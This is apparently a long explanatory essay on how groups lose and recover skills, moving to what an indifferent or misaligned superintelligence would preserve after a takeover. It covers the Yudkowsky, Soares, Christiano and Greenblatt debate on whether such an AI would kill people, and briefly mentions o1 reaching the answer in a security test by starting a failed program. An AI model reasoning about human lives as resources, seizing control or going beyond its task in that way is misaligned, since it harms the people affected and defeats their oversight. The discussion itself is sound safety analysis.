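Explorers who wintered with the Polar Inuit in 1853 and 1861 found that they had no kayaks, bows and arrows, or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears). Their snow houses lacked the long entrances that kept other Inuit houses warm. They couldn't hunt caribou or efficiently catch the fish that filled the local streams, and their population was shrinking.

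They remembered kayaks and bows but didn't know how to make them, and in about 40 years nobody worked it out. Bows were difficult because, as Boyd and colleagues explain, the Inuit had no suitable springy wood and made short bows out of driftwood, horn or antler. A short bow bends sharply and breaks easily, so they shaped it carefully and lashed a web of sinew to the back, the side that stretches when the archer pulls the string. Someone who remembered only the outline of the bow would probably have made one that snapped.

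Around 1862, a group of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived, and the Polar Inuit immediately adopted the missing tools. Their population then grew. Around 1900, their kayaks still looked more like the large, wide ones of Baffin Island than the slim ones used elsewhere in Greenland, which is good evidence that they had copied the design instead of reinventing it.

So the group didn't bring the tools back in 40 years, even though it needed them and knew that a solution existed. But the group was small and spent much of its time finding food. An AI could test a million virtual bows in an afternoon if it had an accurate simulation of how frozen antler bends and breaks.

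### A formula for losing skills

An epidemic can destroy knowledge in a season. A group might also lose skills gradually because it has too few people to learn from. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that this happened in Tasmania.

People walked to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, when it was joined to Australia. Rising seas cut it off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and barbed spears. Older Tasmanian sites also contain bone tools. At Rocky Cape there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago. The bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago.

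Henrich's model represents a skill, such as making nets, by a number for each person. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, and most do worse. The model uses three quantities:

- N is the number of people learning from one another.
- α is how far a typical learner falls short of the person they copy.
- β is how widely the learners' results vary.

Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve on which a few people do far better than the rest. The change from one generation to the next then comes from two opposing effects:

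1. In a group of N people, the best one is on average β ln N above the group's average. (ln is the natural logarithm.) A larger group is more likely to contain somebody exceptional.
2. When everyone copies that person, the new average is α − εβ below the best, where ε is a constant of about 0.577. The correction εβ appears because a few lucky or inventive learners pull the average up.

Subtracting the second amount from the first gives:

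change in average skill = −α + β(ε + ln N)

The smallest group that avoids losing the skill is the one for which this change is zero. Setting it to zero gives ln N = α/β − ε, and therefore:

N* = e^(α/β − ε)

A skill with a high α/β is hard to copy, and learners' attempts at it don't vary enough to make up for the loss. The number of learners it needs rises steeply:

| α/β | Smallest group that keeps the skill |
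|---|---|
| 5 | about 83 |
| 7 | about 616 |
| 9 | about 4,550 |
| 11 | about 33,600 |

Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, gives an example with archers. A grandmaster who scores 150 on a test trains a class, and a typical student then scores 30. In this example, α is 120 and β is 20. With 1,000 students, the formula predicts that the best will score about 180 and can take over as a better grandmaster. With ten students, the best will score only about 88, and the next class will learn from someone much worse. The class needs about 227 students to maintain the standard.

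Henrich estimated that N in Tasmania was roughly 800 to 1,000, based on a population of about 4,000 and leaving out children and people who wouldn't normally learn the skill. If isolation reduced N from 4,000 to 1,000, the α/β of the hardest skill the group could keep would fall from about 8.9 to about 7.5. People would slowly lose skills between those two levels while continuing to improve at easier ones. This fits the evidence that Tasmanian stone tools got somewhat better during the same period.

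The model also implies that clever Tasmanians could have reinvented a lost tool many times without bringing it back for good. If too few people learned to make it well, it would have disappeared again within a few generations, perhaps without leaving anything for archaeologists to find.

### Did the Tasmanians really lose much?

In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), the anthropologist Dwight Read objected that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for the work they needed to do. Difficult skills take time to learn, and people may abandon them when they change how they get food. On this view, the Tasmanians sensibly chose simpler tools, and a shortage of experts had little to do with the change.

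Henrich replied that someone who has never seen a boomerang can't know whether it is worth the trouble of learning to make one. He also compared the most complex food-getting tools of different hunter-gatherer groups by counting their parts. Groups in colder places tended to have more complex tools, and temperature explained about half of the variation. This pattern predicted a score of about 27 for a climate like Tasmania's, but the actual score was 7. Two island peoples off northern Australia make a neater comparison because their islands have the same effective temperature. The isolated Tiwi had much simpler tools than expected, while the tools of the people of Groote Eylandt, who kept in touch with the mainland, were close to the prediction.

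Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, challenged both the model and the history. They argued that bone points are the only kind of artifact the Tasmanians are known to have given up. The other missing items may never have existed in Tasmania. Bone points are also easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are harder to make, and they passed on a large repertoire of songs, dances and stories. If the Tasmanians had lost bone points because they had too few learners, they should have lost some of these first.

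This is a serious problem for Henrich's account of Tasmania. He suggested that people used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing, so a more complicated skill may have disappeared with the tools, but clothing rarely survives for archaeologists to examine. Even the best-known loss, fishing, is uncertain. Fish bones disappear from the archaeological record about 3,800 years ago, and Tasmanians later refused fish that Europeans offered them, but one archaeologist has proposed that the older bones came from the stomachs of seals.

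Vaesen and colleagues also doubted that everybody copies the most skilled person. In many small societies, children learn mainly from their parents, and the effect of population size disappears if people learn only from their parents or copy the majority. People could also make up for the loss of an expert by practicing more.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, answered that children commonly learn from a parent first and then from someone better. If only a fraction p of learning comes from the best person and the rest from parents, the formula becomes:

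change in average skill = p × [−α + β(ε + ln N)]

Skills then change more slowly, but the smallest group that can keep them stays the same, as long as p isn't zero. Krist Vaesen himself had found in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* that the main result still holds when skill follows an ordinary bell curve, though a shrinking population is then somewhat less likely to lose its skills.

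The wider evidence is mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) studied 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits. But Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that compared population size with other explanations, and only two supported population size. Most of the others pointed to environmental risk, such as the risk of a food source failing. *Expanding the causal menu* cites a count in which more than two-thirds of tests went against the population-size explanation. Henrich and colleagues reply that many tests used census figures, whereas population size should include everyone who exchanges ideas, even across group borders.

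Laboratory experiments have also produced conflicting results. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which larger groups built up more skill. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing earlier ones. The planes improved over the generations when each participant saw one person's planes, but not when each saw those of two or four people, possibly because participants then had too much to remember.

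The formula is still useful for showing how a group can lose skills without anyone becoming less intelligent, but it doesn't show how often this has happened. The Polar Inuit are stronger evidence of loss than the Tasmanians, because visitors saw them without the tools and later saw them using the tools again.

### What people rebuilt

Deaf children in Nicaragua created a sign language, which is far more complicated than a kayak. Before the late 1970s, most deaf children there grew up in hearing families, rarely met other deaf people, and communicated with gestures that each family had made up. Then new schools in Managua brought hundreds of them together. The teachers tried to teach them Spanish and lip-reading, with little success, but the children began combining their gestures on the playground and on the bus.

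Within a few decades, they had created a full language. Much of the grammar came from younger children, who learned the early signs and made them more systematic. The psychologist Ann Senghas and her colleagues reported in 2004 that older signers often showed something rolling downhill in a single movement, as a hearing person might. Younger signers tended to use one sign for rolling and another for the direction, which let them reuse each sign in other sentences.

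Something similar happens in zebra finches. A young male normally learns his song from an adult, and one that grows up alone sings an abnormal song with an irregular rhythm. In 2009, Olga Fehér and her colleagues reported that young finches that learned from such a bird copied his song with small changes. Later birds learned from these pupils, and after three or four generations the songs were close to those of wild finches.

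In both cases, the general form came back without the particular content. The Nicaraguan children developed a language with rules and a large vocabulary, like other languages, but they didn't recreate Spanish or any earlier sign language. The finches' songs had a normal structure, but the birds couldn't have recovered the particular song that the isolated male's father sang.

These recoveries still depended on heritage, because the children had human brains ready to learn and organize a language, and the finches had a preference for certain patterns of sound. In Hanson's terms, they had lost part of the cultural layer but kept the biological and mental ones. The recoveries support Byrnes's argument that brains can invent language without a teacher. But an AI with a different mind might settle on a very different form of communication, as the Diplomacy program DORA settled on its own conventions.

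The children also needed one another. Deaf children who grow up without other signers usually invent gestures, and may put them in a regular order, but they don't develop a full language. In Managua, each new group of children could start from what the previous one had made, so inheritance resumed almost as soon as there was something to pass on.

Children have been learning languages since languages began, so evolution has had time to prepare their brains for it. People have no comparable inborn tendency to build kayaks, so the Polar Inuit had no such head start.

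### What changes when minds can copy files

Most of the losses in Henrich's model come from imperfect copying, and computers copy almost perfectly. If α is zero and learners still vary, the formula gives an N* of about 0.56, so even one learner would be enough to keep a skill. An AI that stored its kayak designs in several places wouldn't lose them if an expert died.

Perfect copying also reduces β to zero, so the formula then predicts neither decline nor improvement. To improve, an AI would have to introduce variation by trying new things. It could keep the old version in case the new one failed, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does with its archive of agents. Human apprentices can't do this, because a grandmaster eventually dies, even if none of the students is as good.

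Copying becomes imperfect again when two minds can't exchange files. An AI with a new architecture usually can't load an older AI's weights, so it has to learn from text or from the older AI's behavior. Experiments on model collapse show how rare cases can disappear when models learn this way. An AI that learned to prepare nardoo by watching a cook would also copy imperfectly, with an α above zero, and it might miss the same step that the explorers did.

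Adding learners has diminishing returns because N appears inside a logarithm. Going from 1,000 learners to a million raises the gain per generation by only 6.9β. A million copies that all make the same mistake would also count as far fewer than a million learners. Speed could matter more. If a human generation lasts 25 years and an AI completes a round of learning in a day, the AI completes about 9,000 rounds per human generation. That advantage shrinks if each round requires slow physical work, such as building a boat and testing it at sea.

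### Ngo and Yudkowsky on culture

If culture made such a difference to humans, it also affects how much we can infer about AI from human history. The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised this with Yudkowsky in a written conversation in late 2021. Ngo had once found the argument that AI would advance explosively because humans had done so, at least by the standards of evolution, fairly convincing. After looking into the details, he thought that humanity's rise came partly from a "sharp cultural shift" that wouldn't happen again when people trained AIs.

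Yudkowsky accepted that this factor might be missing but said that AI would have others. Human brains can't grow indefinitely or connect directly to one another, whereas developers can run more and more of an AI. He compared this to human communication, "but squared". Ngo answered that it was quite hard at the time to improve a trained neural network by giving it more computing power while it ran. Yudkowsky expected someone to invent designs that could use the extra power. He was right, since models such as DeepSeek-R1 now get better results by writing longer solutions.

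Yudkowsky also drew a different lesson from culture. Human history contained at least one threshold after which progress became much faster. He thought it was better to guess that AI would have strange thresholds too, even if nobody could yet say what they were, than to treat this as peculiar to humans and expect AI to develop smoothly.

Ngo replied that people would do whatever AIs couldn't, which should make AI's effects more gradual. He argued that culture was a sharp threshold for our ancestors because there was no other intelligent species to learn it from. Yudkowsky also expected early AI to fit into industries that were still mostly human, but he thought a later AI could become powerful enough to bypass the human economy.

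Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed more about what human history shows about intelligence. Yudkowsky called humanity "exactly the species that finds it barely possible to do science". He reasoned that if less intelligent ancestors could have done science, they would have built the internet before us. Ngo thought we were the species that could barely manage civilization. He pointed out that people can improve spears and plows by tinkering, but would never discover relativity that way.

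If Yudkowsky is right, Burke, Franklin and the Polar Inuit are evidence about minds that are only just capable of difficult discoveries. A much more capable mind might have worked out the sinew-backed bow in a week, and these cases can't rule that out. They do show that being able to understand a solution is very different from being able to find it, since the Polar Inuit took up the kayak as soon as someone showed them how.

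Ngo's argument about the missing species applies best to AIs that learn from people. Language models learn from thousands of years of culture in their first stage of training, so they never go through a period without it. An AI that started from scratch would have to build its own knowledge, as our ancestors did, unless it chose to learn from people.

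## What an AI in sole control would keep if it did not care about people

Bostrom's best-known example of a dangerous AI has the single final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. In *Superintelligence*, it turns first the Earth and then more and more of the universe into paperclips. If this AI became a singleton and its builders had given it no human values, it would have a reason to keep a book, a species or a person only if doing so led to more paperclips.

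An AI that did not care about people would still want a lot of knowledge. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* points out that even a paperclip maximizer would study physics to build better paperclip machines, but that other parts of culture don't follow from every goal in this way. A lullaby, for example, isn't obviously useful to such an AI the way a steelmaking manual is. The AI might keep the lullaby anyway, because it takes up very little space and the AI can't be sure it will never need it.

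### A rule for storage

The AI could decide what to keep by comparing four quantities:

- s is the cost of storing the item, including the cost of recording it if no record exists yet.
- p is the chance that the AI will ever need it.
- v is what the item would be worth to the AI in that case.
- r is the cost of re-deriving it.

It should keep the item if:

s < p × min(v, r)

Here min(v, r) means the smaller of v and r. If the AI needs something it has deleted, it can either find it again, at a loss of r, or do without it, at a loss of v. It would choose the smaller loss, so that is the most it can lose by deleting it.

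Some invented numbers show how this works:

| Item | s | p | v | r | p × min(v, r) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of square roots | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Delete |
| Proof that took a year to find | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 1 million | 1,000 | Keep |
| Dictionary of a dead language | 1 | 1 in a million | 10 million | Impossible | 10 | Keep |

The AI is certain to need square roots, but it has no reason to store them because it can calculate them with very little computation. It keeps the dictionary because it could never replace it, even though it will almost certainly never need it. If the AI could reconstruct the language for 1,000 units, the dictionary's score would fall to 0.001 and the AI would delete it.

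The hardest number to estimate is p, because the AI has to decide what to keep before it knows what it will need. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had ancestors that had looked like failures. What the AI gives up by storing something also includes whatever else it could have done with the space.

### Logical depth

Something that can be described briefly may still take a lot of computing to re-derive. The rules of checkers fit on a page. In 2007, after an 18-year project, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Along the way, they built a database of the correct result for all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. Anyone with the rules could rebuild that database, but it would take an enormous amount of computing.

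Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, devised a measure of this kind of cost, called logical depth. Bennett (1994), in *Complexity in the Universe*, describes it as the plausible number of computing steps in an object's history. To define it exactly, he imagines a computer running a program that a monkey has typed at random on a keyboard with two keys, 0 and 1. Very occasionally, the program will print a particular string of digits, x, and stop. Let P(x) be the chance of this, and let Pₜ(x) be the chance that it happens within t steps. Then x is "t deep with b bits confidence" if:

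Pₜ(x) / P(x) < 2^(−b)

If b is 20, programs that finish within t steps account for less than a millionth of the total chance of producing x, so x is very unlikely to have come from a quick process. The monkey is much more likely to type a short program than a long one, so an object is deep, roughly, if the shortest programs that produce it all take a long time to run.

A million zeros are shallow because a short program can print them quickly. A record of a million coin flips is also shallow. No short program can produce it, but a program that contains the whole record can print it quickly. An old rock may be shallow too, if a computer could quickly simulate its aging. Bennett considers a fossil deep because it could plausibly have arisen only through a long evolution.

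He also proved that a fast process has only a low probability of turning a shallow object into a deep one, which he calls the slow growth law. Copying an object that is already deep doesn't break this law. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett gives the example of a flask of sterile nutrients. It would take an extraordinary accident for bacteria to appear in it from nothing, but a single bacterium can soon fill it with descendants.

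An AI therefore has a good reason to keep one copy of anything deep that it might need, since it can quickly duplicate that copy but would take a long time to recreate it from scratch. Depth doesn't make something useful, however, so an AI that never expected to play checkers could delete the checkers database, even though rebuilding it would take a great deal of computation.

### Information that no computation can restore

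Path-dependent information, such as the lost language of Lascaux, can't be re-derived, however much effort goes into it. Bennett describes a way of splitting a string of digits in two that shows why. It works like an old method of writing secret messages.

Suppose someone writes a three-letter word, moves each letter forward through the alphabet by a random number of places, and gets KQD. Anyone who has the list of random numbers can recover the word. Otherwise, KQD is equally likely to stand for CAT, DOG or any of the other 17,574 three-letter combinations. A computer can print all of them in a moment, but nothing on the printout indicates which one is right, and a faster computer would not change that.

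Much of our heritage combines depth with accidents of this kind. Bennett points out that different species often have somewhat different proteins that apparently do the same job. He calls these differences "frozen accidents" because evolution might just as well have produced other versions.

| Item | Has a short description? | Logically deep? | If every trace disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | Yes | No | Easy to produce again |
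| Checkers database | Yes | Probably | Recoverable with a lot of computing |
| Record of a million coin flips | No | No | Gone for good |
| Genome of a living species | No | Yes | The accidents are gone for good |

Bennett contrasts the Earth, which preserves many details of its past, with the Sun, whose hot, churning gas probably destroys evidence of old sunspots' positions fairly quickly. An AI that took the Earth apart for raw materials would destroy fossils, ruins and soil as well as libraries, so it would have to decide what to record before it started, when it knew least about what it might need.

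### How much space people would take up

A record of everyone alive would be surprisingly small. There are about 8.2 billion people. If each brain has 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each synapse takes one byte to describe, the total is:

8.2 × 10^9 people × 10^15 synapses × 1 byte = 8.2 × 10^24 bytes

DNA is the densest storage medium that anyone has shown to work. The geneticist George Church and two colleagues calculated in 2012 that one gram could in theory hold 455 exabytes, or 4.55 × 10^20 bytes. At that density, the whole record would weigh about 18 kilograms.

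The population figure is solid, but the number of synapses is at the high end of the usual estimates. Zador's figures give about 10^14 connections per brain. One byte is enough to store the strength of a synapse, since a 2015 study of rat brains by Thomas Bartol, Terrence Sejnowski and their colleagues found about 26 distinguishable sizes, which take fewer than five bits to encode. Identifying the neuron at the other end takes about 37 more bits. Storing both for 10^15 synapses would bring the record to about 100 kilograms. With Zador's lower count, it would weigh about 10 kilograms, less than the original 18.

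The theoretical density is optimistic too. In 2017, Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski reported storing data in DNA at 215 petabytes per gram, about 2,000 times less. At that density, the record would weigh 38 metric tons, or roughly two truckloads. A working emulation might also need details of each cell's chemistry, which could multiply the weight again, but the record would still be tiny compared with a planet.

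Scanning the brains would take far more resources. In 2024, researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimeter of human brain tissue. The method destroys the tissue, which they cut into more than 5,000 slices. Their electron microscope took about eleven months to photograph the slices. A whole brain is more than a million times larger, so at that rate one microscope would need about a million years to scan it.

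A superintelligence would surely have better tools, but it would still have to examine every synapse in 8.2 billion brains. It could avoid nearly all of that work by scanning a sample. A million brains might be enough to learn how human minds generally work, though the AI would have a 37 percent chance of missing any given trait that only one person in a million has. It would also lose the memories of everyone it didn't scan.

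Books, films and websites are much easier to store because people have already recorded them. Genomes are nearly as easy. At 750 megabytes each, the genomes of everyone alive would fit into about 14 milligrams of DNA.

To a paperclip maximizer, 18 kilograms of material is worth about 18,000 paperclips, at a gram each. The iron in the Earth would make about 2 × 10^27. If the record of humanity had one chance in 10^20 of raising that output by 1 percent, it would be worth 200,000 paperclips on average, far more than the 18,000 that could be made from the material used to store it. But 18 kilograms of extra computer hardware might have a better chance of finding the same improvement. An indifferent AI would therefore probably keep most of what is already digital, at least for a while, but it might not consider everybody's brain worth scanning.

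### A little sunlight

Some people expect a superintelligence to leave people a habitable Earth because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky disputes this in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. If it left a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, it would lose about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output.

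Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion, and the same share of his fortune would be $77. He could easily afford to send $77 to everyone who would like it, but he doesn't because he doesn't want to. Similarly, sparing the Earth would take little of the AI's resources, but the AI would still need a reason to do it.

This argument assumes that the AI can always use more energy. Yudkowsky defends the assumption by comparing the AI to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn without any humanlike desire to win. He also describes a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a way to start the program and made it output the answer. These examples show that capable systems can be persistent at a task, but they don't show that a system will try to capture all the sunlight it can,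 as the paperclip maximizer does by definition.

Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, gives two more reasons in *But why would the AI kill us?*. The AI could burn plants and animals for energy. People who have built one superintelligence could also build another, which might become a rival. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them forever.

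One commenter doubted that watching people would take many resources, since several AI guards per person would use only a small share of an advanced civilization's energy. Even if Soares is right, fear of a rival is a reason to get rid of living people, or at least their laboratories, but not to destroy a record of people, which can't build anything while in storage.

### Could people pay their way?

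The AI might keep people because they are useful to it. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, compares an all-powerful AI to a dictator who expects to rule for a long time. Such a ruler taxes his subjects instead of taking everything, because people who lose everything stop producing.

In Thompson's model, the AI wants zinc that people mine. It can steal it all at once, gaining S in the first year and a smaller amount, s, every year after that. Or it can collect a tax, T, every year. Its patience, δ, is how much it values next year's zinc compared with this year's, on a scale from 0 to 1. It prefers the tax if:

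δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

Suppose stealing brings in 100 tons at first and 5 tons a year afterward, while a tax brings in 30 tons a year. The AI will choose the tax if its discount factor δ is at least 0.74. Thompson expects an AI to be very patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He adds that even an AI that enslaved people might give them food, education and health care to keep them productive.

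The model leaves out a fourth option, which is to replace the people. If machines could produce 1,000 tons a year from the same land, no amount of patience would make the AI settle for 30. Thompson's answer is that the AI's own machines would have better things to do, so it would leave zinc to us. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which Yudkowsky illustrates with two countries:

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
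|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead trades 30 of its buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Both save time, even though Freedonia makes both foods faster.

But this arithmetic assumes that the Sylvanians will go on existing, and leaves out whether Freedonia would gain more by taking their land. Horses could pull carts as well after the invention of the car as before, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay, and many were slaughtered. Thompson's argument supports keeping quite a lot of people alive for as long as their work is worth more than the resources they use. With a superintelligence that could build any machine it wanted, their work would probably soon be worth less than that.

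### A very small amount of kindness

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Soares in a comment. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. He thought an AI that spared people would lose resources mostly by expanding more slowly to keep the Earth livable, and that the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

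That range seems reasonable. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe out of reach each year, so a month's delay would lose about one part in 60 billion.

Christiano argued that keeping people alive would take so little of an AI's resources that even a slight preference for doing so would be enough. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and humanity spends far more than that on protecting nature and on respecting gods that most people don't believe in. He thought an AI's preferences would probably be messy, like people's, and might well include some concern for the civilization that built it. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 percent.

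Soares agreed that an AI might care slightly about something like people, but he thought it would then build its own improved version of them. People who love nature might similarly redesign it to stop animals from suffering, and the result wouldn't be the nature they started with.

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives more detailed estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people alive in shelters while industry ruined the planet would take less, and keeping them only as emulations might take about a trillionth. An AI with a very faint preference for human survival might therefore choose the emulations.

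Greenblatt estimates about an 85 percent chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He sees a 20 percent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, perhaps because the AI was in a hurry or neglected such a minor goal. Allowing for other dangers, including the takeover itself, he expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AIs take over, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. These are guesses, and he has changed them before. One reader of his post thought there was no more than a 10 to 15 percent chance that the AI would care even a little.

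Soares, Christiano and Greenblatt disagree less than you would think from these numbers. Greenblatt says that everyone would die if AIs had effectively all the power and no motive, of their own or from outside, to keep people alive. Christiano and Soares mainly disagree about whether a real AI would be completely indifferent. Christiano also thinks people are most likely to die because AIs are fighting each other or still struggling to take control, and a singleton would have neither problem. A secure singleton is therefore one of the better cases for living people if it is even slightly kind, and one of the worst if it is completely indifferent.

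### Aliens, tests and distant bargains

An AI that did not care about people might still keep them for someone who did. Soares accepts that it could plausibly save the state of our brains and sell it to aliens. *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of the online supplement to his book with Yudkowsky, describes a scenario in which the AI sends probes to other stars and one eventually meets a distant civilization that wants a copy of the record of Earth. The aliens then run digital copies of people for their own purposes.

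Selling human records to aliens would work only if the AI expected to meet aliens, some of them wanted the records, and they offered something the AI couldn't get more easily elsewhere. The records would be a good product in one respect, because the aliens couldn't work out the path-dependent information in them for themselves. The storage rule therefore favors keeping the records even if a sale is very unlikely.

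But the AI would need only a file until a buyer appeared, so the argument supports its keeping records, and perhaps someone else running emulations much later. The supplement also mentions brains preserved in amber. Its outlook is bleak, since the copied people could end up in an alien zoo, debating whether everyone had really died. Living people would benefit only if the aliens would pay more for a civilization that had continued without interruption, and if the AI guessed this before it killed anyone.

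Turchin (2021) wrote *Message to Any Future AI* in the hope that a future unfriendly AI will read it. He gives the AI several practical reasons not to exterminate humanity, one of which is that people could cooperate with it. This might persuade a young AI that still needs people to run power stations and factories, but not a singleton that already runs its own.

Another of Turchin's reasons for sparing people is that the AI might be in a simulation built to test it. If sparing them takes a billionth of its resources, and passing the test would double those resources, the AI should spare them as long as the chance of such a test is better than one in a billion. This assumes that the testers would reward kindness. Testers who wanted the opposite would give the AI a reason not to spare people, so it would have to judge which kind was more likely. Even then, it would only have reason to keep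 what the testers would accept, which might be living people or only emulations.

Turchin also suggests an acausal deal, in which two parties who can never communicate each do something the other wants, because each predicts that the other will do the same. For example, people in another part of reality who had kept control of their own AI might build something our AI wanted if it spared us. Our AI would have to accept an unusual theory of rational choice, and those people would have to think saving us was worth the resources. Soares wrote that one version of this idea had seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he looked at it closely. Greenblatt takes such deals more seriously and thinks that even a tiny fraction of willing partners could be enough.

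### Elon Musk's curious AI

Elon Musk hopes that an AI would keep people because they are interesting. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he said that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He wanted to build an AI that was as curious and truthful as possible, which he thought would be safer than programming it with somebody's morality.

Musk gave a fuller version on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He said an AI that eliminated humanity could build only a few more robots as a result, and would lose "the information associated with humanity" and never find out how humanity might develop. He expects people to make up a tiny share of all intelligence and doesn't think they could control something so much smarter than they are.

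Of these arguments, Musk's gives an AI that doesn't love people the most direct reason to keep them alive. Human history hasn't finished, and what happens next is path-dependent, so an AI can't find it in an archive. Musk has also remarked that Mars is boring because it is mostly rocks. Bennett's work supports this, since old rocks can have long but uneventful histories.

But an AI that wants to see something interesting has more options than people and rocks. Patel, the podcast's host, objected that people are less interesting than what an AI could turn them into. He also pointed out that humans try to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees spread across it. Musk replied that people have set up protected areas for chimpanzees. But these areas exist largely because some people care about chimpanzees, and scientists have often caged chimpanzees out of curiosity alone.

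In the Astral Codex Ten post *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), Scott Alexander observed that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI, he wrote, might make half of humanity suffer to compare it with the half that was flourishing, or learn all it wanted to know about us and move on to lizard-people. He himself predicted that it would scan everyone, vaporize the originals and run simulations, most of them crude, until it lost interest. On this account, a curious AI would keep records of people and, for a short time, some emulations, but not living people.

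Alexander also doubted that anyone could build the AI Musk had in mind. Developers who rewarded an AI for exploring Mayan ruins and the moons of Neptune might believe they had made it curious, when it had actually learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system. The easiest way to achieve that would be to empty the solar system, since that would leave nothing to know.

The AI might instead value complexity, under a definition that ranks random noise above people. Bennett's measure, logical depth, would avoid that mistake, since noise is shallow. But rainforests and the fossil record are also deep, so an AI that collected deep things would have no particular reason to choose us.

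Alexander advised first building an AI that follows orders. If Musk told an obedient AI to be as curious as possible and it started dissecting people, he could tell it to stop, whereas an AI whose only goal was to satisfy its curiosity would have no reason to obey.

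## Passing human values on: extrapolated volition and brain emulation

People who don't want to depend on an AI's curiosity or faint kindness could try to pass on their heritage deliberately. Yudkowsky proposed an AI that works out what humanity would want and acts on it. Hanson expected human minds to move into computers as brain emulations, and later AIs to inherit from them.

### What people would want if they knew more

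*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who has to choose between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If he knew that, he would ask for box B. Yudkowsky calls this better-informed wish Fred's volition. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to act on the volition of humanity as a whole instead of following anyone's literal instructions.

The AI would get there in roughly six steps:

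1. It models people's minds, in as much detail as the later steps require.
2. It predicts what these people would want if they knew more and had longer to think.
3. It allows for how they would like to change. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. The AI would go by the Fred who had outgrown it.
4. It predicts how people would influence one another as they matured, because nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.
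5. It looks for wishes that agree. A strong, clear wish of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused wish of 60 percent. Where it can't predict what people would decide, it leaves the options open.
6. It acts on the agreement, which might include replacing itself with a different system or shutting down.

The further the AI extrapolates, the less it should trust the result as a reason to do something. Yudkowsky imagined an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. This would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. An AI that followed this rule would keep a lot of heritage just in case. But later in the same essay, he doubted whether the programmers should build in such rules from the start.

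He meant the procedure as a first step that humanity's volition could then rewrite. If people's wishes turned out too chaotic to combine, the AI should fail visibly and do no harm. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

### Why the AI has to study people

An AI can learn physics from telescopes, but it would have to study people to learn that someone hopes to outgrow his hatred. When a questioner worried that a majority might override an inalienable right, Yudkowsky answered that a Friendly AI (FAI) could learn about such a right only from people who believed in it, because "it isn't recorded anywhere else an FAI can find it."

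A survey wouldn't be enough either, because the AI has to predict how people would change their minds, and for that it needs to know how those minds work. But a very detailed model of a person might itself be a person, and the AI would then be creating people just to consult them. Yudkowsky suggested using rougher models to learn about humanity as a whole. For example, the AI might be 99 percent confident that between 78 and 82 percent of people would agree on something.

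If the AI could extrapolate each individual perfectly, a random sample of about 2,700 people would give it that much precision. But if only one person in 10,000 held a particular value, the sample would have a 76 percent chance of including no one who held it. Yudkowsky wanted to take everyone alive into account, which would at least give rare values a chance to count.

Yudkowsky's January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* explains why he didn't expect an AI to arrive at human values by itself. He argues that a future without a detailed inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth", and that losing just one important value could ruin the future. His main example is boredom. A mind with nearly every human value but no dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another mind might seek the feeling of making discoveries without ever making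 any.

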